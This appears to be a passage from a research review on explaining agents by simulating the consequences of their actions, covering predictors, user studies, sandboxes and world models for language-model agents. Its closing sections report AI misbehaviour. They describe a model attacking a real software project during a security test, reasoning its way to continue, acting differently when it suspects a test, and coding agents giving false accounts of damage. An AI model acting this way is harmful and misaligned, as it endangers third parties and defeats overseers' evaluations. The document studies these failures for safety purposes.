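With an error of 0.44, the predictor could give a drop-off a 6% chance when the true figure was 50%. For every event except refuelling, the largest error came after an action that the policy did not choose, and those are the actions users ask "why not" questions about. The low average errors are also less impressive than they look, because a drop-off is likely at only a few of the 30 forecast steps and its true probability at most of the others is close to zero.

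Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the predictors are accurate for all actions. Typical forecasts are accurate, but some are bad, and a user can't tell which. Adding confidence intervals, which Ruggeri and colleagues suggest for future work, would help.

The observed errors were mostly underestimates, because every table starts at zero and each horizon depends on the one before it. Errors can therefore accumulate here too, but during training rather than while a simulation runs.

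Training each predictor took 5 million steps, ten times as many as training the policy. Answering a contrastive question by simulation takes 44,400 steps (740 rollouts of 30 steps for each of two actions), so 5 million steps would answer about 113 questions. One set of rollouts also covers every event, while the taxi needed six predictors. If each predictor required its own experience, training all six would take as many steps as answering about 676 questions. Trained predictors make sense for a taxi whose passengers ask questions every day, but probably not for a developer with a few dozen questions. They can also learn from real experience when no transition model exists.

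### Building the forecast into the agent

Towers and colleagues' Temporal Reward Decomposition makes the forecast part of the agent. For each action, the agent's network outputs the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards. The agent adds these numbers to get the Q-value and usually takes the action with the highest total. Its choices therefore depend on the forecast, whereas deleting Yau and colleagues' belief maps would not affect their agent's choices.

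Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has one of 3.52. The decomposed values show where the difference comes from:

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

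Both routes bring 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down only because the coins come sooner.

During training, each output learns from the one before it. The reward expected three steps from now, for example, should match the reward expected two steps after the next state, apart from the discount. This rule seems to make it possible to learn single-step forecasts directly from exploratory experience, although Ruggeri and colleagues say that nobody can. Subtracting their own update for $F_h$ from the one for $F_{h+1}$ gives the same kind of rule, which moves $O_h(s,a)$ towards $O_{h-1}(s',a')$.

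Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents instead of starting from scratch. Each new agent learned from 1 million steps of the old agent's stored experience and then from 4 million steps of its own. This took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the agents processed about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary ones. With 25 forecast rewards, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals, although these figures come from a single training run for each game:

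| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Other agents forecast 40 rewards. The expected rewards peaked every 8 or 9 steps in Space Invaders, where the player shoots aliens, and about every 15 steps in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks. For the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared firing immediately with waiting. Firing immediately brought one reward forward and made no difference after that, probably because the agent would otherwise have fired a moment later.

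They also drew a separate saliency map for each forecast reward. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, while the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. A saliency map for the whole Q-value would have mixed the two.

Longer forecasts need more outputs, but the developer can reduce the number by grouping steps. A 30-step forecast needs 30 outputs, or 6 if each output is the total reward for 5 steps. The user then knows only roughly when each reward will come.

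The method forecasts only rewards. If the drone flew over a playground on its way to the coins, and the reward function ignored playgrounds, the forecast would be the same as for a route that avoided them. Retraining also produces a new agent, so a company that wanted to explain an agent already in use would have to replace it with the retrained one or assume that the two behave alike. Ruggeri and colleagues' predictors leave the original policy unchanged.

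### Predicting or simulating

A trained predictor answers almost at once, which suits a passenger in a moving taxi. But it can forecast only the outcomes that somebody chose before training. If no predictor covers schools, the system can't tell the passenger whether the taxi will pass one. A simulator can run the policy and check each state for a school.

Both kinds of predictor also assume that the agent takes one different action and then returns to its usual policy. A user might instead ask what would happen if the taxi refuelled whenever its tank was half empty. This is a new policy, so it would need new predictors, whereas a simulator only needs the foil policy. When the developer updates the agent, the old predictors may no longer be accurate, but the simulator can run the new policy immediately.

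Another kind of model predicts future states without simulating the steps in between. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) introduced the $\gamma$-model, which takes a state and an action and generates a state from a random later time step. The probability that this time step is $k$ steps ahead is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$, so with $\gamma=0.95$ it is 20 steps ahead on average.

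The model learns partly from its own predictions. With probability $1-\gamma$, the training target is the next state. Otherwise, the target is a state the model predicts from the next state.

According to *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), a model that predicts distant future states directly learns to look far ahead during training, so each prediction takes a single pass through the network. Generating 740 future states would take 740 passes, compared with 11,100 steps for 740 rollouts of 15 steps each. The developer could then run a new classifier on the generated states and wouldn't have to choose every outcome before training.

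However, the generated states don't show the order of events, and how often an event appears in them depends on both how likely it is and how soon it happens. Suppose the monster catches the agent on the fifth step in 12% of runs, and the agent stays caught. With $\gamma=0.95$, only 9.8% of the generated states would show a capture. A school that the taxi passes in a single step would appear in very few generated states, even if the taxi passed it on every trip.

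These models also used to be inaccurate over long horizons, because errors in their own predictions fed back into training. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports accurate predictions over horizons more than five times as long as those of earlier methods. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, which trains the model on states that came later in real recordings. But recordings are limited in length and often come from several policies, so a model trained this way would predict the behavior of those policies rather than that of a new foil.

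A system can combine the approaches by training predictors for common questions and running simulations for the rest. If it stores its rollouts, it needs only a new classifier to answer a later question about a different outcome on the same routes. A developer can also use a few hundred rollouts to check a predictor on actions that the policy rarely takes, where Ruggeri and colleagues found most of the largest errors.

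## Do people understand an agent better after seeing its simulated future?

People probably do understand an agent better after seeing its simulated future, if someone carefully chooses which consequences to show, but the evidence is thin. Some researchers have only asked people which explanation they liked. Others have tested whether people could predict an agent, find its faults or learn from it, but most of these experiments changed something else along with the simulated future. The largest improvement came from showing people what an agent was used to seeing, not what would follow from its actions.

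### Preference and understanding

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of prepared explanations of the grid world. Participants picked the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, then said what had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers acknowledge that explaining a single move may have seemed trivial, because the best move on such a simple grid was usually obvious.

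Participants didn't have to predict the agent's actions, so someone who misread an explanation could still have preferred it. Some examples listed every consequence and others listed only the differences from the second-best action or policy, but the published results include no comparison of the two. Van der Waa and colleagues planned a larger study of what people learn from the explanations and how this relates to trust.

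*Explainable Search* (2023) also measured preference. In its preliminary results, people preferred explanations that drew on several parts of a search algorithm's tree of possible futures over explanations based only on the current state.

Amitai and colleagues measured both preference and understanding, and got conflicting results. They trained three agents to drive on the simulated motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right. One agent earned 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants watched four scenes of each agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritised.

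In the first experiment, each of 115 people saw one of four kinds of explanation. One group saw only the agent's driving. Another saw COViz, the video in which a red rectangle shows where the second-best action would have led. A third saw a bar chart of how much each reward contributed to the Q-value, and a fourth saw both COViz and the bars. In the second experiment, 49 people tried all the explanations except the plain driving.

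| What people saw | Correct, first experiment | Satisfaction (1–7), first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 31% | 5.40 | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 4.90 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 | 63% |

People who saw the combination were clearly the most accurate in both experiments. Yet 57% of the people who tried all three ranked COViz first, although they scored lowest with it, and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant found the combination "too confusing for me". In the first experiment, the group that saw only the driving was the most satisfied and the least accurate, though the differences in satisfaction could be due to chance.

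It is hard to tell how much the simulated futures helped. COViz alone scored higher than plain driving, but the paper reports no statistical test of that difference. Adding COViz to the reward bars raised the score from 45% to 64%, but the combined display also included bars for the rejected action, which the reward-bar group did not see. Comparing the bars for two actions directly shows which reward led the agent to choose one over the other, so the extra bars might account for some or all of the gain.

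The scores for the separate explanations were also low. Each question named two rewards, so a person guessing between them would be right half the time. Amitai and colleagues still describe both explanations as better than random. This would make sense if the survey offered a third answer, such as "no preference", because guessing would then score 33%.

How well COViz worked also depended on the choice of scenes. When the researchers picked scenes with a large gap between the Q-values of the two actions, the agent corrected the forced move so quickly that the two futures looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is closer to what a foil policy does.

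### Predicting what the agent will do

People who understand an agent should be able to predict what it will do in a situation they haven't seen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. The agent usually failed when it started in a different room. Participants watched ten videos of the agent, then saw it in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behaviour from three possible continuations.

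One group watched randomly chosen runs from the familiar room. Another watched runs from the same room that included the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. For the third group, a separate program first steered the agent to places all over the grid, and the videos showed what its policy did from there. Each group had ten people:

| Videos | Picked the right behaviour |
|---|---|
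| Random runs | 4% |
| Runs with the agent's most certain moments | 15% |
| Runs from all over the grid | 36% |

Guessing would score 33%, so people who saw even the best videos did about as well as chance. The other videos misled people by showing the agent doing well. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that reached the goal, and many participants presumably chose it. Frost and colleagues noticed that people tended to assume an agent that succeeds in one situation will succeed everywhere.

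In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. The three groups were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, and the differences could be due to chance. Each of the two agents in this task could reach the goal from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "it will fail" would have scored about 75%, higher than any group.

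People learned little from these videos, even though the videos were accurate rollouts of the agent's real policy in a simple grid. This may be partly because the participants were online workers with little time to study the agent. The results also show that the starting points matter, so a developer who shows only rollouts from ordinary conditions may leave users overconfident about unusual ones.

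### Leaving out what two policies share

Van der Waa and colleagues' method shortens an answer by removing the parts that the agent's route and the user's route share. The user has less to read but may have to fill in the missing parts. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested a similar trade-off with explanations of policies in a maze.

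Participants memorised a rule for a player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her. They then saw a decision tree describing another player's policy and had to predict that player's move from a marked square. In the complete version, every branch ended in a move. In the contrastive version, a branch ended in "same as Alice" wherever the two players agreed. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones nine or ten.

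| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster to use | Felt easier | Accuracy (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90%, 80% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84%, 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Participants were faster with complete trees, or found them easier, whenever those trees were no larger than the contrastive ones, and did no worse with them when they were larger. Forgetting Alice's rule can't explain this, because 98% of participants remembered it when the researchers checked halfway through. But applying the rule was an extra step, which probably took time.

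The results may not hold for everyone. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people and excluded the 36 who failed the practice questions twice, so the remaining participants were unusually comfortable with decision trees.

The trees described actions, not consequences, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about simulated futures. But leaving out shared consequences could cause more problems than leaving out shared actions. Narayanan and colleagues' participants already knew what Alice would do. A user who asks "why not go right?" knows which moves they proposed, but not what those moves would lead to. If the program leaves the forest out of its explanation because both routes cross it, the user never learns that they do.

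Leaving out the outcomes that both routes share does no harm if the user only wants to know which route is better, but it matters if they are about to follow the agent through the forest. A sensible answer would therefore start with the differences and let the user open the full list. If the full list is short, the program might as well show all of it. For example, when two routes have four outcomes in total and differ in three, leaving out the shared outcome shortens the list by only one line.

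### Choosing which consequences to show

An experiment with curling gives the best evidence that showing people well-chosen consequences can teach them something. In curling, players slide rocks across ice towards a target, and a rock in front of the target can guard another one behind it. In *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*, Silva, Bowling and Lelis (2021) used a program that plans its shots by simulating the rest of the game. They recruited 122 people, most of whom knew almost nothing about the sport.

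Everyone saw the program's recommended shot in one position, along with its estimated 63% chance of winning. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a few slightly different shots, with a sentence on how each difference would affect the chance of winning. For example, the chance fell by 12 points if the rock didn't touch the tee line, which runs across the middle of the target. The researchers' system chose these shots by sampling 10,000 variations of the recommended shot and finding the features that best separated good results from bad ones. A third group saw the same number of alternatives, but the system chose them based on the features that separated the results worst.

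Participants then chose one of two shots in each of four new positions, or answered that both were equally good or equally bad. Random answers would score 1 out of 4 on average.

| Explanation | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Recommended shot only | 1.68 |
| Alternatives with uninformative differences | 1.61 |
| Alternatives with informative differences | 2.83 |

The third group serves as a control, showing that extra information alone didn't help. People improved only when the alternatives differed from the recommended shot in ways that mattered. This fits Lipton's account of contrastive explanation, in which a good answer identifies what makes the difference.

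The participants' written reasons support the same conclusion. The group with informative alternatives mentioned protecting a rock, or hiding it behind another, in 73% of their reasons, compared with 38% for those who saw only the shot and 25% for the remaining group. However, reasons were optional, and participants gave them for fewer than 40% of answers.

All four test positions depended on the same idea as the example, so the experiment shows that people learned one lesson and could apply it to other positions. It also tested their understanding of curling, not of the program. Someone could learn good strategy from an agent and still be unable to predict when it will make a mistake.

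### Finding out what went wrong

Singh and colleagues tested whether people could diagnose an agent's failure. The researchers changed something in the environment, then showed 70 participants videos of agents failing to make coffee or making it inefficiently. All participants also saw four snapshots from each run. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with an image from the reverse world model, meant to show the state the agent had expected. The other 33 did not see these images.

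To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
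| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The improvement was large and statistically significant in every scenario. People with the images took no longer than people without them, about three and a half minutes per scenario.

But the experiment made the task unusually suitable for this kind of explanation. Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted each agent to a single layout, so the generated images probably resembled that layout, and a participant could find the fault by spotting the difference between two pictures. A screenshot of the kitchen before the change might have worked just as well.

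No group saw such a screenshot or a rollout of what the agent's actions would lead to. The experiment shows that people can use a picture of what an agent is used to. It can't show whether simulated consequences would have helped, or whether the images would still help with an agent trained in many layouts.

Simulated futures are more directly useful when the agent itself plans with them, because a mistake in the simulation can cause a bad decision. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin et al., 2021) studies such an agent in a strategy game where two players buy troops to attack each other's bases along two lanes. Before each move, the agent uses a learned transition model to build a tree of possible futures covering the next minute. Three developers and two designers of the system spent about four hours looking for faults in trees from games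 the agent had lost, concentrating on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply.

The five people found several predictions that broke the rules of the game. In one, a damaged base regained health, which is impossible. In another, the opponent had troops that none of its buildings could produce. They needed to know the game to spot these errors, but they didn't need to understand the neural network that made them. However, the five people had built the system, and Lam and colleagues had no comparison group.

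The same research group, in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), then gave people from outside the project explanations of the same agent with and without its predicted future states. This study comes closer than any other here to isolating the effect of seeing a simulated future. Participants who had the predictions could use them to show that the agent was wrong, but the study was qualitative, so it did not measure how much the predictions helped.

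Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, measured people's success at finding an agent's faults, but everyone in their experiment saw the agent's predictions. The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They searched the agent's tree for faults, and the researchers scored them on ten known ones, of which five were errors in the predicted states and five were errors in the estimated chances of winning.

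One group searched however they liked. The other followed a review procedure adapted from US Army debriefings. They had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, and they had to finish each line of the tree before moving to the next.

| | Free search | Review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of all ten faults found | 8% | 23% |
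| Share of errors in predicted states found | 9% | 26% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 12% | 18% |

The procedure roughly tripled the share of faults people found. Khanna and colleagues describe its users as almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that overstates the effect because the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

The low detection rates matter more for simulated explanations than the improvement from the procedure. The researchers told everyone to look for problems and exaggerated some of the faults to make them easier to notice. Even so, people who searched freely missed 91% of the errors in predicted states, and those who used the procedure missed 74%. A passenger or patient who isn't looking for errors would probably notice even fewer.

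### Trust and accuracy

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the generated images were more accurate and expressed more trust. They were also more satisfied and reported less mental effort. But in the scenario with the non-essential object, 73% of them still got the cause wrong. They rated their trust only once, after all four scenarios, so it's unclear whether they trusted the images less when the images helped less.

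Singh and colleagues interpret the ratings as trust in the agent, although participants had just watched agents struggle in every scenario. Greater trust in the explanations would be easier to justify, since they helped participants find out why the agents struggled.

People's confidence did not track their accuracy in the COViz experiments. In the first experiment, people who saw COViz alone were right 42% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5. People who also saw the reward bars were right 64% of the time but rated their confidence at 4.03.

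None of these experiments tested whether people rely less on a simulated future when it is wrong. Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that they often wouldn't, because participants missed most of the errors. Those participants also knew that a base can't regain health, so they had a rule for spotting some errors that many users would lack. For example, someone watching a generated video of a robot gripping a cup by the handle has no similar rule for telling that the real cup would slip.

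To test this, researchers could give several groups the same agent and the same questions. One group would see only the agent's behaviour, another its Q-values, another a rollout of its policy, and another both that rollout and a rollout of the user's alternative. Participants would predict what the agent will do and what would happen under the alternative, then decide whether to let the agent act. In some cases, the researchers would deliberately show a wrong simulation. If people's trust were well founded, they would rely on the agent less in those cases.

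The choice of environment would matter too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. People can learn the rules of a small grid in minutes and check a forecast against them, but in a hospital ward or on a busy street they would need the explanation more and be less likely to notice if it was wrong.

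## Can language-model agents be explained by simulating them?

Simulation can show what a language-model agent would do to a set of files or a database, if someone can copy them. It is less reliable when a second model has to predict how a website or an outside service would respond. Unlike the grid-world agent, language-model agents also read text about their surroundings, and they may behave differently when that text suggests they are being tested.

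### What plays each part

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and to a program that carries out its requests and returns the results. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a Markov decision process whose state includes the user's instruction and the agent's past actions and observations. For a simulation, the state must also include the software itself, because the contents of a database affect what a command does even if the agent has never looked at them.

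| Part | On the grid | For an agent that manages a database |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule for choosing a move | The language model with its instructions and tools |
| State | The agent's tile and what lies next to it | The history of the session and the contents of the database |
| Action | A move | A message or a command |
| Transition model | The rules of the grid | A sandbox copy, or a second model that predicts the output |

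A language model can act differently when given different instructions or tools, so the simulation has to use the same ones as the agent. It also has to handle the session's history the same way. When a session gets too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, which may omit something important. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context. A simulation that kept the full history would not reproduce this kind of failure.

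### One migration, two simulators

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's full name in one database column. An agent proposes a migration, a script that changes the structure of the database, to split the names into first and last names. The owner asks, "What will happen if you run this migration?"

Running a script in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, can show what the script would do without anyone having to predict it. Comparing the copy before and after might show that the script changed 40,000 records and left 312 customers with an empty last name because they had entered only one word as their name.

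But the sandbox has no shoppers, so the rehearsal won't show any orders failing. On the live site, the migration might lock the customer table for four minutes, and every order in that time would fail. The database might also notify a mailing service whenever a record changes. If the sandbox lets those messages through, the rehearsal will email 40,000 real customers, but if it blocks them, the owner won't learn that the migration would send those emails.

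The other way is to have a second language model read the script and predict its output. This requires no copy, so it also works for a payment service that the owner doesn't control. The model might well warn about the lock, a common problem with migrations. But it can't count the one-word names without seeing the data, and it may predict a line reporting success because that is the most likely output of a migration script.

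Either simulator can also stop too early. If the migration fails halfway, the agent might restore a backup, or it might delete the table and start again. A preview of the command alone shows neither outcome. To predict what the agent would do, a program has to let it continue in the simulator until it finishes, and repeat this several times because a language model's responses usually differ somewhat between runs.

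### Holding back real effects

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that runs the agent's commands but keeps the changes separate from the user's files until the user accepts them. The user reviews what the commands did instead of a transition model's prediction, which could be wrong.

An ordinary approval prompt shows the command but not what running it would do. In one example, an agent asks to build a program that depends on a compromised package. The command looks harmless, but running it reads the user's login key and changes their command-line settings.

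Showing agents the effects of their commands also helped them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. Relying on an agent's own account would be much riskier. In the public reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

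YoloFS can't take back a key that the agent has already read and sent to someone, so it prompts for permission before sensitive reads. It also covers only files, so it could hold back the migration if the database were a file on the owner's computer, but not if the database ran on another company's server.

### How accurate are predicted pages and screens?

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments. They compared models given only three examples with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table shows how often the predicted response exactly matched the environment's actual response.

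| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Outputs of software tools | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

The figures for text adventures are too low because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can reliably predict a search result or a customer record that it has no information about.

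The last column covers whole tasks. Seven agents chose their actions inside the simulated environment, and the researchers replayed those actions in the real one. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop, actions chosen in simulation succeeded about two thirds as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

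A user would want to know how often a predicted success is false. This ratio doesn't show that, but the results for text adventures do. Every simulated run by GPT-4o-mini succeeded, but only 69% of the same action sequences succeeded in the actual game. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of the sequences succeeded in the actual game. The simulator had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour, and Li and colleagues think weaker agents got into situations that its training data didn't cover.

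Starting the shop simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to almost 1. This suggests that in the migration, too, the agent could search the real database for one-word names, since reading doesn't change the records, and simulate only the step that alters them.

Similarity to the real page's wording is a poor test of a predicted page. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a predicted shop page that is nearly all correct but lacks the product the agent was looking for. It proposes that the agent should make the same decision on the predicted page as on the real one. That criterion suits training an agent, but it isn't enough for an explanation. If the prediction leaves out a pre-ticked box for a monthly subscription, and the agent ignores such boxes, its next click will be the same on both pages, but a user relying on the prediction won't learn about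 the charge.

For agents that operate a screen, a model can predict the next screen as either a description or an image. Descriptions lose the layout, while images take more computation. *MobileDreamer* (2026) reports that most existing systems look only one step ahead. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) found that image models can repeat the current screen when the real one would change a great deal, so a user who asked about a "delete account" button might see a preview in which nothing happens. A plain description may be the better choice, because agents in *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) benefited more from information such as "a dropdown menu appeared" than from accurate pixels.

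People's responses are harder to predict than menus. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) considers several replies a customer might give but predicts only one. An explanation based on that reply would have the same weakness as van der Waa and colleagues' single most probable path.

### Agents seldom use a simulator well

A developer could let the agent decide when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this with nine models that process both images and text. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, solving Sokoban puzzles and controlling a robot arm. At each step, the agent could try an action in a simulator or carry it out for real.

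Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. Performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when agents were allowed or required to use the simulator. In the tasks that involved acting, only the GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator. Llama models called it most often but gained little. Among the GPT models, the larger ones called it less.

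The simulator for those tasks was an exact clone of the environment, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the results. Qian and colleagues attribute the results to agents asking for unhelpful simulations, misreading the output or failing to act on it. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do better. Still, a system meant to inform a user shouldn't depend on the agent to decide whether to run a simulation. The surrounding program can run one before every risky action and send the result directly to the user.

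Training an agent to write its own forecasts has a similar pitfall. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained only on examples of forecasts learned the format without the ability to predict. Their remedy trains the model on future events at an earlier stage and later rewards it for accurate forecasts. Part of the reward is

$$R=I-(q-I)^2$$

Here $q$ is the agent's stated probability of success, and $I$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that fails scores −0.81 if it stated 90% and −0.04 if it stated 20%. The average score is highest when $q$ equals the agent's actual chance of success.

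### Showing consequences before approval

Most systems that predict the consequences of an agent's actions pass their predictions to a program. *SeerGuard* (2026) predicts the effect of a phone agent's next action so that it can intervene before an unsafe one. Li and colleagues had agents simulate checkout in the online shop before paying, and pay only if the simulation predicted success. GPT-5's success rate rose from 51% to about 54% with up to four checks, but was only 51.5% with up to 50, perhaps partly because more attempts gave the simulator more chances to predict success for a bad purchase.

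Users seem to want previews. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students were unhappy that an agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. But it may be impossible to preview every step of a longer task without running the earlier steps first, because later actions depend on their results.

No published study appears to have tested whether people make better decisions about a language-model agent after seeing a simulation of its future actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, proposes previews of an action's effects and hypothesizes that they would help, but does not test this.

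*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that looks harmless but contains the raw invoices. The researchers showed each of 80 people one of four approval screens and collected 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

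| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference from the log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study took the consequence from records of where the file's contents came from, not from a simulation. A simulated preview could be wrong, and this study doesn't show whether people would notice.

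### Replaying an episode with one fact changed

Simulation can also test an agent's explanation of a past action. Suppose the agent ran the migration without a backup and said it did so because the database was a test copy. An investigator could restore the session to just before that decision, edit the history so that it describes a live database, and let the agent continue in a simulator. If, over many runs, the agent skips the backup as often as it does with the original history, its explanation was probably wrong.

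*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that such changes were by far the most effective way its investigators found to check a hypothesis about a model's motives. It also warns that it can be hard to tell how a change affected the agent. A sentence saying that the database is live might make the agent more careful or make it suspect a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used replays to investigate an incident from July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. It had described the project's maintainer as simulated. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported what happened when they changed that description in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*.

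The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in every run.

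So the model's description of the maintainer as simulated doesn't seem to explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably using a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. Explicitly telling the model not to attack had far more effect than the facts about the maintainer, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

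A rollout without the changes would have shown the attack but not that the stated reason was irrelevant to it. Questioning the model would also have been misleading. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear for only three models.

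The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate analysis by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the session, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% figure doesn't measure how often the model attacks when it starts the task afresh. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

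### When the agent recognises a test

Anyone who uses rollouts to explain a policy assumes that it acts in the simulator as it would in use. A language-model agent can act differently if it notices signs of a simulation, such as an implausible file or a web page with invented details. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often.

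They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The simulation may overstate the danger, since the model might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real.

A model that recognises a test of its conduct can instead behave better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, was being tested. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising such tests.

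For example, suppose an agent deletes data without a backup in 10% of real sessions but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of simulated sessions, the rate of such deletions in the simulation will be 2%.

Reading the agent's reasoning catches some of these cases. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but correctly identified the purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have already had enough clues without mentioning them.

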